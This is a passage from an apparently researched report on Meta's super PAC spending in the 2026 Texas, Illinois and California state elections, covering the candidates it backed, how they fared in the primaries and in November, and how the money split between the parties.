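Some support for candidates might not appear in those filings. In May, according to the same tracker, Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. It backed them with what it called "paid awareness campaigns", run by an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI. These are issue advertisements, which don't expressly call for a vote, and the network didn't disclose how much it spent on them. If ATEP bought similar advertising, it would not appear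 in a search for independent expenditures.

The example also shows that not every AI-funded advertisement in a state race is Meta's. The tracker counts 71 candidates in 26 states as targets of AI money from all three networks. Of these, the only ones identified as Meta's targets ran in the Texas and Illinois primaries.

### What remained

The four committees' confirmed spending was about $3.25 million, or 8% of their $40 million in net funding. It covers the party arms' spending in the first quarter and META California's support for Becerra. The use of most of the remainder is unknown. It can't be assumed to be unspent, because ATEP and META California had months of campaigning after the first quarter and also had to pay for staff, consultants and research.

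For those two committees, the table's last column therefore shows the maximum balance after refunds and confirmed spending. The real balances were probably lower. Another $5 million of Meta money went to a committee called California Leads. If META California made that payment, its maximum balance falls from $15.8 million to $10.8 million. For the party arms, the column shows actual balances on March 31. In the bottom row, the first figure assumes that ATEP paid the party arms, and the second assumes that Meta did.

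| Committee | Given | Transferred | Spent | Refunded | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATEP | $45 million | Up to $5.5 million to the party arms | Unknown | $22 million | At most $23 million |
| META California | $20 million | Possibly $5 million to California Leads | At least $1.2 million | $3 million | At most $15.8 million |
| Forge the Future Project | $2.75 million, including $1.365 million under Meta's name | None known | $1.36 million by March 31 | None known | $1.39 million on March 31 |
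| Making Our Tomorrow | $2.75 million, including about $750,000 under Meta's name | None known | $694,332 by March 31 | None known | $2.06 million on March 31 |
| All four, counting each dollar once | $65 million or $70.5 million | $5.5 million or nothing to the party arms | At least $3.25 million | $25 million | At most $36.7 million or $42.2 million |

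## Spending reports and results in Texas and Illinois

In the March 2026 primaries, Meta's two partisan super PACs backed sixteen candidates for state office. Forge the Future Project supported twelve Republicans in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow supported four Democrats in Illinois. Eleven of the Texas candidates won their primaries, but only one of the Illinois candidates did. In November, three of the Texas primary winners lost their seats, and Republicans lost control of the Texas House.

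### Data centers in Texas

Meta has data center projects in Fort Worth, Temple and El Paso. *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers* (Lee, 2026) puts the cost of the El Paso project at $10 billion. That is about 8,000 times what Forge the Future Project reported spending on Texas candidates before the primary. Texas has hundreds of data centers running or in development, more than any state except Virginia. Companies build there because electricity is fairly cheap and the state regulates construction lightly.

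Residents worry that new data centers will raise their electricity rates, use up scarce water and take over farmland. Texas counties have few powers over land use, so local officials can do little to slow construction. In Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, the dispute was over a moratorium on the centers.

Only the state legislature can settle such disputes for all of Texas. It holds a regular session every other year, and the next begins in January 2027, so the winners of the 2026 elections will write any new rules. The Texas Tribune reported that the Republican leaders of both chambers had listed data centers and water among their priorities for that session. Phil King, a Republican state senator, said at a hearing a few weeks after the primary, "Everywhere we go, people are asking us about data centers."

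The legislature had already passed a broad AI law in 2025. According to Lee, it bans using AI to make child pornography or sexual deepfakes, and it bans AI systems that infringe constitutional rights, discriminate or encourage self-harm. Data centers were the larger issue that the legislature had not yet resolved.

Not all Texas Republicans opposed regulation. Dan Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, said he was "all in for AI" but wanted data centers to supply their own power so that other customers' rates would not rise. The complaints about data centers were coming from farmers and rural landowners, many in Republican districts. Meta therefore had reason to care which Republicans won, even though the party looked certain to keep both chambers.

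Waltens notes that Meta has not publicly said what it wants from the Texas legislature. Its statement about candidates who embrace AI development is too broad to check against a vote. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, told Lee that he thinks the companies want to stop any limit, "because once something gets through, it's hard to reverse it." He was describing the industry in general, and the filings do not show that Meta asked its twelve candidates for such a commitment.

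Other technology companies and executives also put money into Texas politics. Texas sets no limit on gifts from individuals, and Governor Greg Abbott received at least $1.6 million from technology executives in 2025. Elon Musk gave $500,000 through a trust to the Texas Senate Leadership Fund, a committee Patrick launched. The fund spent $50,000 on each of two Senate candidates, while Meta's committee spent more than $150,000 on each of three. Google gave tens of thousands of dollars to the legislative caucuses of both parties.

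### The twelve Republicans

Waltens took the sums below from the committee's campaign finance report. State records available at the time ran only to the end of February, so the sums exclude any spending in the last days before the March 3 primary.

| Candidate | Office | Seat | Spent by Meta's committee | March primary | November election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | Comptroller | Acting comptroller | About $495,000 | Lost | Not on the ballot |
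| Trent Ashby | Senate, District 3 | Open | About $194,000 | Won | Won |
| David Cook | Senate, District 22 | Open | About $174,000 | Won | Won |
| Brett Ligon | Senate, District 4 | Open | About $152,000 | Won | Won, after a special election in May |
| Cole Hefner | House, District 5 | Incumbent | Nearly $38,000 | Won | Won |
| Cody Harris | House, District 8 | Incumbent | Nearly $38,000 | Won | Won |
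| Morgan Meyer | House, District 108 | Incumbent | About $29,000 | Won | Won |
| Helen Kerwin | House, District 58 | Incumbent | $27,000 to $30,000 | Won | Won |
| Pat Curry | House, District 56 | Incumbent | $27,000 to $30,000 | Won | Won |
| Caroline Harris Davila | House, District 52 | Incumbent | About $23,000 | Won | Lost |
| Lacey Hull | House, District 138 | Incumbent | About $21,000 | Won | Lost |
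| Janie Lopez | House, District 37 | Incumbent | Just under $9,000 | Won | Lost |

Hancock accounted for 40% of the money and the three Senate candidates for 42%. The eight House members accounted for the remaining 18%, an average of about $27,000 each. None of the twelve competed in the May 26 runoff, which Texas holds when no candidate wins a majority in the primary.

### The comptroller's race

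The comptroller is the state's chief financial officer and decides which data centers qualify for an exemption from state sales tax, so Meta has a direct interest in the office.

Kelly Hancock, a former state senator, had been acting comptroller since July 1, 2025. On the web page *Proven Results Over Campaign Promises*, his campaign presented him as already doing the job and asked for donations to "keep Kelly". He had Governor Abbott's endorsement and half a million dollars of Meta's money behind him, but voters had never elected him to the post. He lost the primary to Don Huffines, another former state senator. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Huffines avoided a runoff, which means he won more than half the vote.

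Huffines did not become comptroller either. *A Flip In The Texas House* (Montoya Coggins, 2026) reports that Democrats won every statewide office in November. Hancock would have faced the same electorate if he had won the primary.

An early warning had come from his old Senate district, where Taylor Rehmet, a Democrat, won the special election on January 31 by 57% to 42%, according to TX Roundtable, a website that tracks Texas races. Forge the Future Project launched its first digital ads less than three weeks later.

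### Three open Senate seats

All three Senate candidates won their primaries easily. Ashby had the closest race, in East Texas, where the Republican senator Robert Nichols was retiring. Branch Politics' *Texas State Senator, District 3, Republican Primary* gives Ashby 71,784 votes, or 62.3%, against 43,381 for Rhonda Ward, a first-time candidate who had served on the state party's policy committee.

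A businessman gave Ward $2 million, according to a headline in The Texas Tribune, ten times what Meta's committee spent on Ashby. Ward said the donation came with "no strings attached." Tiffany Muller of End Citizens United told Lee that spending as much as the technology committees did can be very effective in legislative races, particularly in rural areas with small media markets. District 3 is that kind of area, but Ward, who had the much larger known donation, lost there by almost 25 points.

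Cook, a state representative and former mayor of Mansfield, ran for the seat of another retiring Republican, Brian Birdwell. According to Branch Politics' *Texas State Senator, District 22, Republican Primary*, Cook won 58,113 votes, or 67.4%, against 20,660 for Jon Gimble and 7,471 for Rena Schroeder. Meta's committee spent about $3.00 per vote for Cook and $2.70 per vote for Ashby.

Ligon, the district attorney of Montgomery County, beat Charlie Miller by 75% to 25%. TX Roundtable places Ligon in District 4, which Brandon Creighton had left to become chancellor of Texas Tech. The Houston Chronicle article reposted by The Weaker Party mistakenly describes Ligon as running to replace Mayes Middleton of Galveston, whose seat was District 11. The Republican nominee there was Dennis Paul.

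Lee counts ten of the eleven legislative candidates as advancing to November and one as facing a special election in May. The eleventh, Ligon, had also won his primary, but Creighton's departure meant that District 4 needed one election to fill the rest of Creighton's term and another for the full term that followed. Ligon won the special election on May 2 with 26,068 votes to 8,662 for the Democrat, Ron Angeletti, and took office on May 19. Democrats gained no Senate seats in November, so Ligon, Ashby and Cook will all be in the majority when the session opens.

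The three candidates do not all belong to the same wing of the Republican Party. In January 2025 Cook was the hardliners' candidate for speaker of the House and lost to Dustin Burrows, who had the support of most Democrats and some Republicans. Ashby's opponent came from the party organization. Meta probably did not choose its candidates by their side in the party's internal disputes.

### Eight House members

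Meta's spending on Texas House races was small by the standards of the state's campaigns. The largest sum, nearly $38,000, was less than a tenth of what the average incumbent in a contested Texas House race raised in 2022. The money also went to members who were already likely to win renomination. Of the more than 70 Republican House members who sought another term, only two lost their primaries.

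Four of the eight candidates Meta supported, Hefner, Harris, Kerwin and Curry, came from districts that Donald Trump had won in 2024 by between 36 and 65 points. They received about $133,000 in total and were unlikely to lose to a Democrat in the fall. Meyer, Harris Davila, Hull and Lopez represented closer districts and received about $82,000 in total. Giving more to candidates in safe districts makes sense for a committee working on a primary, since the primary effectively decides who wins those seats.

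All four of the closer districts were on the Democrats' national target list by June. Lopez's had been on it since January, before Meta's committee spent anything, and she received the least money. In November, Lopez lost to Oziel Ochoa, Harris Davila lost to Chris Jimenez, and Hull lost to Tyler Smith. Meyer, in Dallas, was the only one of the four who won.

These losses were part of a much larger Republican defeat. Downey (2026), in *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave*, reported that Democrats began the night with 62 of the chamber's 150 seats and were on course for 83. They took the House for the first time in more than two decades and defeated both Abbott and Patrick. Their gains included District 96, which Cook had given up to run for the Senate.

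Hardly anyone had expected Democrats to win the Texas House. In late October, forecasters still rated it as likely to stay Republican, and the head of the House Democrats' campaign arm had offered a "conservative estimate" of five to eight gains. When Meta's committee chose its twelve candidates in February, all of them Republicans, the conventional view was that Republicans would be writing Texas law in 2027. Five of the eight House members on its list will now serve in the minority. Vikki Goodwin, the Democrat who beat Patrick, is due to preside over the Senate, although Downey reported that the Republican majority there was expected to consider new rules to limit her powers.

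One of the two leaders who had put data centers on the agenda is therefore no longer part of the debate, and the other, Burrows, has lost his party's majority in the House. Complaints about water and electricity continue. The Democratic House may be more willing than its predecessor to act on them, but the Republican Senate, which has three Meta-backed members, can block its bills.

### Advertisements about taxes and schools

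FP1 Strategies, a political consulting firm in Virginia, handled nearly all of the Texas spending. Waltens lists the work as digital advertising, mail and phone calls, all aimed at primary voters. These methods suit a legislative race because a campaign can mail or call likely Republican voters in one district, whereas a television ad may reach viewers in a dozen districts.

The first digital ads, for Hancock, Ashby and Ligon, appeared on Friday, February 20, three days after early voting began and eleven days before the primary. The committee's report covered only the period through the end of February, but it already included all the sums in the table.

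The Hancock ad did not mention AI or data centers. The Chronicle article describes it as about education as well as taxes, subjects that suited a candidate for chief financial officer, so the ad would have looked ordinary in any Republican campaign.

The Texas Tribune suggests why an AI company would pay for the Hancock ad, which mentioned neither AI nor technology investment. Polls showed that most voters were skeptical of AI and did not want data centers in their communities. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, came slightly closer to mentioning AI in its ad for Chris Gober, a Texas candidate for Congress, which praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China".

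This practice can be defended on the grounds that parties, unions and business groups have always run ads on whatever issues move voters, and that a candidate's tax record is a fair thing to praise. It is harder to defend when the audience would probably vote against the ad buyer's interest. A Republican in East Texas who opposed a nearby data center might have wanted to know that a company building data centers had paid for the message, although the committee's Texas name did at least include Meta's.

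### What Meta had at stake in Illinois

In June 2025 Meta signed a 20-year agreement with Constellation Energy to buy power from the Clinton nuclear plant in central Illinois. Illinois had also acted on AI earlier than most states. Governor JB Pritzker had signed laws that restrict how employers use AI in hiring and bar AI systems from acting as therapists, and legislators had introduced bills on data centers. The investor brief that put Meta's first payment at $750,000 linked the money to a vote on a social media tax.

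Any of these would give the company a reason to want allies in the state government. The tax would affect Meta's main business, and the data center bills would affect its plans for growth. Its choice of the Democratic super PAC is easier to explain, because Democrats held 78 of the 118 seats in the Illinois House, and in most of Chicago the winner of the Democratic primary goes on to take the seat.

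### Four Democratic primaries

Making Our Tomorrow reported $694,332 to the IRS, of which about $641,000 can be traced to campaigning for the March 17 primaries. IPM Newsroom's figure of about $750,000 was probably the committee's Illinois budget. Divided evenly, the traceable spending would come to roughly $160,000 for each of the four candidates, close to what Ligon received in Texas. The press totals don't break the spending down by candidate, and the actual shares may have been far from equal.

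| Candidate | District | Seat | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Kendrick | House, District 12 | Open | Litcy Ludvic Kurisinkal (second) | Won, 47.5% to 23.8% |
| Adam Braun | House, District 13 | Open | Demi Palecek (winner) | Lost, 10.9% to 42.7% |
| Aja Kearney | House, District 34 | Apparently open | Cleopatra Cowley | Lost |
| Jaime Andrade | House, District 40 | Incumbent | Miguel Alvelo Rivera (winner) | Lost |

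Kendrick, a member of the Lincoln Park High School council, ran for the Chicago seat that Margaret Croke gave up to seek the state comptroller's office. He won 8,719 votes, twice as many as Kurisinkal, and two other candidates finished further behind. Stand for Children IL PAC (2026), an education group's political committee, had endorsed him in January, before Making Our Tomorrow registered in the state. More than 18,000 people voted in the Democratic primary and 971 in the Republican one, so his nomination made him almost certain to win the seat.

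Braun had the worst result of the sixteen candidates. He finished fourth of five in District 13, with 2,915 votes to Palecek's 11,367. Palecek, whose campaign was the only one known to have attacked Braun over Mark Zuckerberg's support, won by almost 32 points. The attack can't account for a gap that wide, particularly since James O'Brien and Sunjay Kumar, whom Meta did not back, also beat Braun.

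Andrade was the most natural choice for a technology company. His official biography, the Illinois General Assembly's *Jaime M. Andrade, Jr. (D)*, records that he had represented District 40 since August 2013 and had created the House committee on cybersecurity, data analytics and information technology. Stand for Children and G-PAC Illinois, a gun control group that had given his voting record an A, also endorsed him, but he lost to Alvelo Rivera.

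United Working Families, a progressive political organization in Chicago that endorsed Alvelo Rivera, was openly hostile to AI money. In its *Statement on the 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026), which celebrated his nomination, its leaders accused the AI lobby of spending heavily "in hopes of curbing regulations that protect workers, our neighbors, our privacy", along with air and water. Alvelo Rivera's own views on data centers may be narrower or broader. The leaders also named the wrong AI committee for his race. They blamed Think Big, which had spent its money on congressional candidates, and left out Making Our Tomorrow, which had spent money to defeat Alvelo Rivera.

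Outside groups spent more than $50 million on the Illinois primaries, and Meta's committee accounted for little more than 1% of it. A pro-Israel network and the cryptocurrency industry each spent many times as much as the committee, which may help explain why a progressive group writing on election night did not mention it.

Kearney's race in District 34 is the least documented. PPIA and PPGR Action's *2026 Primary Voting Guide* (2026), from two Planned Parenthood political groups, lists her alongside Cowley. Stand for Children and G-PAC Illinois both supported Cowley, the first because of schools and the second because of guns. Kurisinkal and Cowley do not appear to have campaigned on AI, so their races are poor evidence of how voters felt about it.

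### The sports-betting committee that lost the same races

According to IPM Newsroom, American Future PAC, which the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel fund, backed Andrade, Kearney and Braun, as Making Our Tomorrow did. American Future PAC spent more than $2.5 million in ten legislative races in the Chicago area, hoping to stop towns and cities from taxing sports betting. Its candidates won seven of those races and lost the three in which Meta backed the same candidates.

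Kendrick was not among the betting committee's ten candidates, so Meta won the one race it entered without the betting companies and lost the three in which both took part. This may be a coincidence, since there were only four races. The betting committee's winners included four incumbents, who may have needed less help, and both committees may have hired people who misjudged the same three districts.

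The overlap weakens the argument that Meta's candidates did poorly because voters punished them for taking help from an AI company. Voters in those districts could just as well have disliked the betting money, or big outside money of any kind. The betting committee spent an average of $250,000 a race, so it probably spent more than Meta did in each of the three. The overlap also makes it harder to blame the losses on a lack of money, since two corporate committees were paying for the three candidates' publicity.

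### Incumbents and open seats

Meta says it prefers incumbents and candidates for open seats, and every candidate on its Texas list fits that preference. All eight House candidates were sitting members, and all three Senate candidates were running for seats that the previous holder had left or was leaving. Whether Hancock counts as an incumbent depends on the definition, because he held the office without having been elected to it, but he was not challenging an incumbent.

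The Illinois list fits almost as well. Andrade was an incumbent, and the members for Kendrick's and Braun's districts were running for other offices. It is less clear whether District 34's representative, Nicholas Smith, was running. The PPIA and PPGR Action guide, which marks sitting members with the title "Rep.", does not list him. That suggests he was not running, but the guide also leaves out some candidates in other districts. If he was on the ballot, Kearney was the only one of the sixteen challenging a sitting legislator.

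If Hancock is counted as an incumbent, eight of the ten incumbents Meta backed won their primaries, as did four of its six candidates for open seats. Much of the incumbents' success came in the Texas House, where few members of either party lost. The two Meta-backed incumbents who lost were Hancock, on whom Meta spent more than on any other incumbent in Texas, and Andrade, the only incumbent it backed in Illinois.

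This preference makes sense for a company that will have to lobby whoever wins. A failed attempt to unseat a legislator makes an enemy of that person, and even a successful one can alarm colleagues. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that AI committees were spending on candidates who already agreed with them "to elect kindred spirits". He was discussing Congress, but the description also fits Meta's choices in the states. With the possible exception of District 34, Meta's party arms did not back a primary challenger to any sitting legislator in Texas or Illinois, however unfriendly to the company that legislator had been.

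## Spending reports and results in California

In California, Meta funded META California and, together with Google, a separate committee called California Leads. META California's only known candidate is Xavier Becerra, a Democrat who ran for governor. California Leads concentrated on the legislature and spent several times as much.

### Why Meta wanted influence in Sacramento

Meta is based in Menlo Park, California, and the state has been among the most active in regulating AI. When the company announced META California in August 2025, the legislature was considering SB 53, a bill on safety reporting by AI developers. *New Meta PAC backs candidates opposing strict AI rules* (Çelebi, 2025) described the committee as a way to support candidates critical of such laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, more than eight months before the primary, so the committee's election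 spending could affect only later policy, including any attempt to tighten or loosen the new law.

Engadget's *Meta is launching a California super PAC* mentions a 2024 law that protects actors' digital likenesses and a measure against election deepfakes that faced challenges. By 2026, technology companies were also lobbying to shape half a dozen data center bills, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026). Meta had spent a record sum on lobbying California officials in 2025.

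The governor's race was open because term limits barred Newsom from running again. His veto of the 2024 AI safety bill shows that a sympathetic governor can block a bill the industry failed to stop in the legislature.

Meta had already made $219,800 in direct campaign donations in California, according to CryptoRank. Most of the money went to political committees, and some went to candidates of both parties, including James Gallagher, a Republican running for lieutenant governor, and Anna Caballero, a Democrat running for treasurer. META California could spend far more, but it had to do so under Meta's name because California has the strictest sponsor disclosure rules of the three main states.

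### The money for Becerra

Meta entered the governor's race about two weeks before the June 2 primary. On May 21, The American Prospect (2026) reported that the company had put $950,000 into a pro-Becerra PAC that week. Tom Steyer, a billionaire Democrat, was running against Becerra. His campaign's *Steyer Highlights Special Interests Buying Becerra and Keeping Costs High* reports another $245,000, for a total of just under $1.2 million. Anastasakos gives the same rounded figure in October, so META California probably spent little or nothing more on Becerra during the summer.

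A voter guide by the news organization CalMatters gives a much lower figure, $478,572, which makes META California the fifth-largest outside spender supporting Becerra. The guide may count only what the committee spent on its own campaigning. If so, the committee gave the other $716,000 or so to another pro-Becerra committee, and the guide would list that money under the recipient's name. The Prospect's description of the $950,000 as a payment into a PAC fits this. If the whole $1.2 million went to another committee, Meta's total would be closer to $1.7 million, but the October figure makes $1.2 million more likely.

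Both sums were small for this race. According to CalMatters (2026), Steyer had spent $213 million on his own campaign, the most in any California primary for governor. The largest pro-Becerra committee, sponsored by labor and community health organizations, spent $17.2 million.

Becerra advanced to the November election against Stephen Hilton, a Republican. Steyer was eliminated, as was Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, who had raised more from the technology industry than any other candidate. Greene (2026), in *Tech Billionaires Have Poured Historic Sums Into California Races*, reported that Mahan had 4% of the vote with about 60% of ballots counted.

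Meta has not explained its choice of Becerra. The Prospect, which is hostile to the company, pointed out that polls showed him as the most likely winner and that Mahan's campaign was failing. Other wealthy donors later came to the same conclusion. The Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race* reports that Rick Caruso, a property developer who had backed Mahan, gave Becerra the maximum $39,200 on June 30.

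Meta also had a reason to want Steyer to lose. His campaign said he was the only candidate with a plan to tax AI. In another statement, *Special Interests Spend Record $51 Million to Boost Xavier Becerra*, the campaign listed Meta among the funders of the California Chamber of Commerce's spending in the race. Steyer for Governor also reported that a committee tied to the Chamber spent $1 million attacking him near the end. It is unclear how much of that money came from Meta. California's campaign finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC, 2026), lists two energy companies, Edison International and PG&E, as the top donors to a committee that the Chamber sponsors.

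### What META California did with the rest

The support for Becerra accounts for about 7% of the $17 million that META California kept after its refund to Meta.

The FPPC lists META California's only other known payment, $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a bond measure for veterans' and affordable housing. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same campaign $500,000 each, although OpenAI's president and Anthropic fund opposing sides of the fight over AI regulation. The measure had no opposition committee large enough for the FPPC's list. High housing costs make it harder for San Francisco Bay Area companies to recruit, and supporting a housing bond is also an easy way to please the unions and Democratic politicians who want one.

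Including that payment, the committee's known political spending is about $1.8 million, or 11% of what it kept. That left at most $15.2 million, before subtracting the costs of staff, consultants and any spending on other candidates.

### How the top-two primary changes the choice

The top two candidates advance from the primary regardless of party, so two Democrats can face each other in November. Democrats hold about three-quarters of the seats in each chamber of the legislature, and in many districts a Republican has no realistic chance. CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026) reports that outside groups concentrated in the fall on legislative races in closely divided districts with a Democrat and a Republican on the ballot, and in safe Democratic districts where two Democrats with different politics faced each other.

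When both candidates are Democrats, a company can support the one friendlier to business and seek votes from both parties, since Republicans have no candidate of their own.

Republicans in the legislature have too few seats to pass a bill or block one that Democrats agree on, so a company that wants to change AI legislation in Sacramento has more to gain from deciding which Democrats serve than from electing a few more Republicans.

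### California Leads

Meta gave $5 million to California Leads in December 2025, and Google gave the same amount. Meta's contribution probably came from the company itself, not from META California. When one committee gives to another, the FPPC's list shows the donor committee's main funders. The list shows Meta Platforms and Google for California Leads, but META California as the contributor for Proposition 1. If the company paid directly, the $5 million is in addition to the $65 million it put into its own committees and did not reduce META California's balance.

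Meta does not list California Leads among its four super PACs. Google gave the committee as much as Meta did, so its choice of candidates can't be attributed to Meta alone. The committee's name mentions neither company. California treats a donor as a committee's sponsor if it supplies at least 80% of the money, and neither company meets that test because they contributed equally. A donor can also qualify as a sponsor in other ways, such as by setting the committee's policies.

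Helton (2026), in *Thank U, next*, reports that the committee spent $8.84 million between January and June. If the two companies' money was spent equally, Meta's share was half of that, $4.4 million, which is more than all four of Meta's own committees are known to have spent.

The table lists Becerra alongside the three California Leads candidates for whom individual sums are known. Those three sums come from *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide*, Firstenberg's report for the Phoenix Project, a group critical of technology money in California politics.

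| Candidate | Party | Office | Committee | Support | June 2 primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier Becerra | Democrat | Governor | META California | About $1.2 million | Advanced |
| Andrae Gonzales | Democrat | Assembly, Bakersfield area | California Leads | More than $1.66 million | Advanced |
| Mark Pulido | Democrat | Assembly, District 67 | California Leads | More than $1.25 million | Advanced |
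| David Penaloza | Democrat | Assembly, District 68 | California Leads | More than $820,000 | Advanced |

Firstenberg says most of this money went into the candidates' own accounts, but the state's limit on contributions to candidates rules that out, so nearly all of it must have been independent spending. Greene's figure for Pulido, almost $250,000, is much lower and may cover only one payment.

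These were large sums for state legislative races. California Leads spent more on Gonzales alone than Forge the Future Project reported spending on all twelve of its Texas candidates. Part of the reason is that an Assembly district has about half a million residents, more than twice as many as a Texas House district.

Several corporate donors spent money on Pulido's race. Crystal Zermeño of the advocacy group California Common Good writes in CalMatters' *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California's Legislature* (2026) that outside spending in District 67 reached $10 million, about 98% of it favoring Pulido over Ada Briceño, a Democrat and former hotel worker who had led a union local. Grow California, a committee founded by the cryptocurrency billionaires Chris Larsen and Tim Draper, spent $2.6 million for Pulido and $1.5 million against Briceño. Airbnb spent $1.2 million,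 about as much as California Leads. Briceño was eliminated, and Pulido went on to face Paulo Morales, a Republican.

In District 68, Penaloza finished fewer than 1,000 votes ahead of Jessie Lopez, a Santa Ana city councilwoman. Firstenberg counts this as a defeat for Lopez, but she also advanced under the top-two rule, and the FPPC lists committees for both candidates in the November election. California Leads gave $100,000 to a business committee supporting Penaloza, while unions and their allies gave $2.46 million to a committee supporting Lopez. A California Medical Association committee, whose top donors are Meta and a doctors' group, also supported Penaloza. Meta's money therefore reached this race through at least two groups other than META California.

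Eleven of the twelve legislative candidates whom California Leads or Grow California supported advanced from the primary, according to Firstenberg. That is a higher rate than Making Our Tomorrow's one win in four in Illinois, but two candidates advance from each California primary, so a candidate can finish second and still count as a success. The total also combines the two committees' candidates and does not show how many went on to win seats.

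Both Briceño and Lopez had called for regulating AI. Grow California paid for the attacks on them, while California Leads mostly promoted the candidates it supported. California Leads' advertisements for Gonzales featured a union electrician. Firstenberg found that both committees avoided mentioning AI or the technology industry.

Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, suggested a reason for that caution. He told Greene that being "tech-aligned—at least overtly so" may not help a California Democrat. The same concern may also explain why META California spent so little. Any advertisement it bought had to carry Meta's name, while California Leads had a name that voters did not associate with the company. Advertisements in California must still identify a committee's largest donors, so the neutral name makes the connection less prominent without hiding it. Meta may also simply have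 preferred California Leads because Google shared the cost.

### What Meta asked for and how critics answered

At the launch of META California, Brian Rice said that the regulatory environment in Sacramento "could stifle innovation, block AI progress, and put California's technology leadership at risk". Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* lists the three positions that Meta wanted candidates to share. They are almost the same as ATEP's aims on AI, parental control and American technology. None of them commits a candidate to a vote on a particular bill, so it is unclear from them whether Meta wanted to repeal SB 53, weaken it or only prevent further laws.

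The sharpest criticism came from Steyer's campaign. Steyer for Governor's *Meta this morning announced another round of layoffs* contrasted the $950,000 for Becerra with the 8,000 job cuts that Meta announced hours later. Steyer's spokesperson, Kevin Liao, called Becerra the company's "best bet to protect their profits". The statement does not show that Becerra had promised Meta anything. It describes Becerra's plans for regulating AI as thin, and a company might prefer a candidate with few commitments to one who wants to tax it.

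Zermeño objects to the scale of the money, arguing that billionaires are using recent gains in wealth to choose a legislature for themselves. She also argues that a network of committees often hides who is paying. California Leads is a mild example of this because its two main donors are on the public record.

Johnson and Kimelman report that outside spending on California's legislative races had passed $128 million by October 29, up from $74.2 million in 2022. Technology interests had provided at least 20% of the contributions to the groups that spent the money. The industry says it is speaking up for itself like any other interest group.

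Some of Meta's opponents also spend money on state elections. Helton, who says Google and Meta fund California Leads to avoid laws that would hold them accountable, works for Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of trial lawyers who earn their living by suing companies. The association's political committee gave $450,000 to a group supporting John Erickson, one of the state Senate candidates Helton's article recommends.

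## How the money was divided between Republicans and Democrats

Meta's Republican and Democratic super PACs received the same amount of money in early 2026, but the Republican one spent about twice as much. Democrats are ahead in known spending when California is included. The records do not show which party, if either, benefited from most of the $65 million.

### Texas and Illinois

According to ProPublica, Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow each received $2.75 million between January and March. Together they spent about $2.05 million in those months, of which the Republican arm spent $1.36 million (66%) and the Democratic arm $694,332 (34%). The split by number of candidates was more lopsided, with twelve Republicans in Texas (75%) and four Democrats in Illinois (25%).

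Counting candidates is the least useful of these measures because it gives Janie Lopez, who got less than $9,000 of help, the same weight as Kelly Hancock, who got roughly $495,000 from the committee, according to Texas Scorecard. Average spending per candidate was higher for Democrats in Illinois, at about $160,000, than for Republicans in Texas, at $102,500.

Spending on Hancock also accounts for most of the Republican lead in dollars. Without him, the Texas candidates' total falls from $1.23 million to $735,000, compared with about $641,000 in Illinois, and the Republican share of candidate spending drops from 66% to 53%. He was the only one of the sixteen candidates running statewide, and reaching voters costs more in a statewide primary.

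The amounts the arms received are a better guide to Meta's intentions. The payments recorded under Meta's own name favored the Republican arm by about $600,000, but the rest of the money made up the difference. This is very unlikely to have happened by chance, so Meta or ATEP probably chose to fund the parties equally.

### Adding California

Anastasakos puts META California's support for Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor, at about $1.2 million. That raises known spending on Democrats to $1.89 million and leaves the Republican figure at $1.36 million. Democrats account for 58% of the combined $3.25 million and Republicans for 42%.

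This lead is uncertain because the figures cover different months. Most of the Becerra money dates from May, while ProPublica's figures for Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow stop at March 31. If Forge the Future Project spent $534,000 more than Making Our Tomorrow after that date, the two parties would be level again. It had enough money left to do so.

| Measure | Republicans | Democrats | Republican share |
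|---|---|---|---|
| Received by the party arms, January to March | $2.75 million | $2.75 million | 50% |
| Spent by the party arms, January to March | $1.36 million | $694,332 | 66% |
| Candidates in Texas and Illinois | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| Party arms' spending plus META California's support for Becerra | $1.36 million | $1.89 million | 42% |
| The same, plus Meta's $5 million gift to California Leads | $1.36 million | $6.89 million | 16% |

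The last row covers California Leads, which Meta and Google fund together and which is separate from Meta's own four committees. Wolffe (2026) reports in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* that the group spent $17 million backing moderate Democrats over more left-leaning ones. The two companies' first contributions totaled only $10 million, so the group must have raised more later. If Meta supplied half of the $17 million, the Democratic share of Meta's known spending rises from 84% to 88%.

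In a statement reprinted by Route Fifty (2026), Meta repeated that its California money would help candidates "no matter their party affiliation". Its smaller gifts fit that description better than its large ones. In 2025 Meta gave 20 sitting California legislators from both parties up to $5,900 each, though it also gave $150,000 to the state Democratic Party. The gifts to legislators totaled at most $118,000, about a tenth of what META California spent on Becerra.

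### How little of the $65 million has a known party

By the end of March, the two arms had received $5.5 million, about 8% of the $65 million Meta put into the first two committees. They had spent only about 3% of the $65 million, and the 66–34 split in Republicans' favor covers only that spending.

The refunds reduced the total without making the split any clearer. ATEP and META California can both support either party, so the $25 million they returned can't be assigned to either one. Of the $40 million left, about $3.25 million went to campaigning that can be tied to a party and $602,000 to a California housing measure. The Republican share of the $40 million would be 3% if Democrats received all the rest and 94% if Republicans did. Neither extreme is likely, and some of the money must have gone to staff and consultants, but the accounts alone don't narrow the range much.

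California makes it less likely that Republicans received a large majority of the money. META California kept $17 million, or 43% of the net funding, and the only candidate it is known to have supported is a Democrat. If it spent nothing on Republicans, ATEP's $23 million would be the only large source of Republican money. At least $2.75 million of that may have gone to the Democratic arm, which would leave at most $20.25 million, or 51% of the total. Republicans could then have received half of the total only if ATEP gave them nearly all of what remained.

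### Each party where it governs

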